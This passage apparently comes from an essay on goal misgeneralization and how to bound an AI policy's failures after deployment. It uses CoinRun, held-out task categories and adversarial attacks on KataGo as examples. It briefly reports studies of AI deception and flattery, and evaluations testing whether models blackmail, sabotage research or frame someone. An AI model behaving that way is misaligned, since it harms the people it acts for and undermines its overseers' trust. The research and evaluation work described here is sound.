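Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Existing benchmarks could already measure all ten problems, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test.

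A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from a dataset. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values. As in CoinRun, the fine-tuning data were compatible with more than one way of behaving in other situations, and something other than those data determined which one the model adopted.

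### Turning broad training into a premise

A common reply is that sufficiently broad training makes deployment resemble training. Companies train language models on many kinds of tasks, and results with varied prompts suggest that this helps. But to support a guarantee, "broad" must be defined precisely enough that someone could show that a model's training was not broad.

One candidate condition is that no situation is more than C times as common in deployment as it was in training. If the average shortfall in training is ε, the average shortfall in deployment is then at most Cε. With C = 10, a shortfall of 0.1% in training becomes at most 1% in deployment. If a share η of deployment falls outside this limit and returns are between 0 and 1, the bound becomes η + Cε.

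This gives a simple account of goal misgeneralization. When the coin is out of place in a share α of training levels and in all deployment levels, C is at least 1/α. The bound becomes vacuous once α is no larger than ε, which is also when the agent can learn the wrong goal under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent the failure. At that share, a training shortfall of 0.1% would guarantee a deployment shortfall of at most 5%.

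C is hard to measure. An engineer could train a classifier to tell training prompts from users' prompts. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two, the distributions differ by at least 20% in total variation. But if it does no better than chance, a better classifier might still detect a difference, so this test can refute the premise but not confirm it.

Another approach is to hold out whole kinds of task from training. If a policy does well on all of 100 held-out kinds, then by the 3/n rule it would fail on at most 3% of further kinds from the same population. As with the robot tested in ten rooms, the sample size is the number of kinds. Kutasov and colleagues' main tests cover three: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Even if these were a random sample and a model behaved perfectly on all three, the upper bound on its failure rate across further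 kinds would be 63%.

No ratio C works for opponents, because an attacker can choose the worst situation. A premise would have to limit the attacker instead, for example by stating that nobody with less than a tenth of the program's training compute can win more than 1% of games. Researchers can refute such a claim by training a successful attacker, as they did against KataGo, but a failed attempt shows only that one method did not work.

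For ordinary users, the most practical option is probably to define task categories in advance, publish each category's share of training, and compare it with deployment logs. If 1,000 randomly chosen logged tasks all fit the categories, at most about 0.3% of that period's tasks fall outside them, at 95% confidence. The comparison assumes that tasks within a category are alike in every way that matters to the policy. For example, categories for CoinRun might well have included the number of enemies and the height of the walls but left out the position of the coin.
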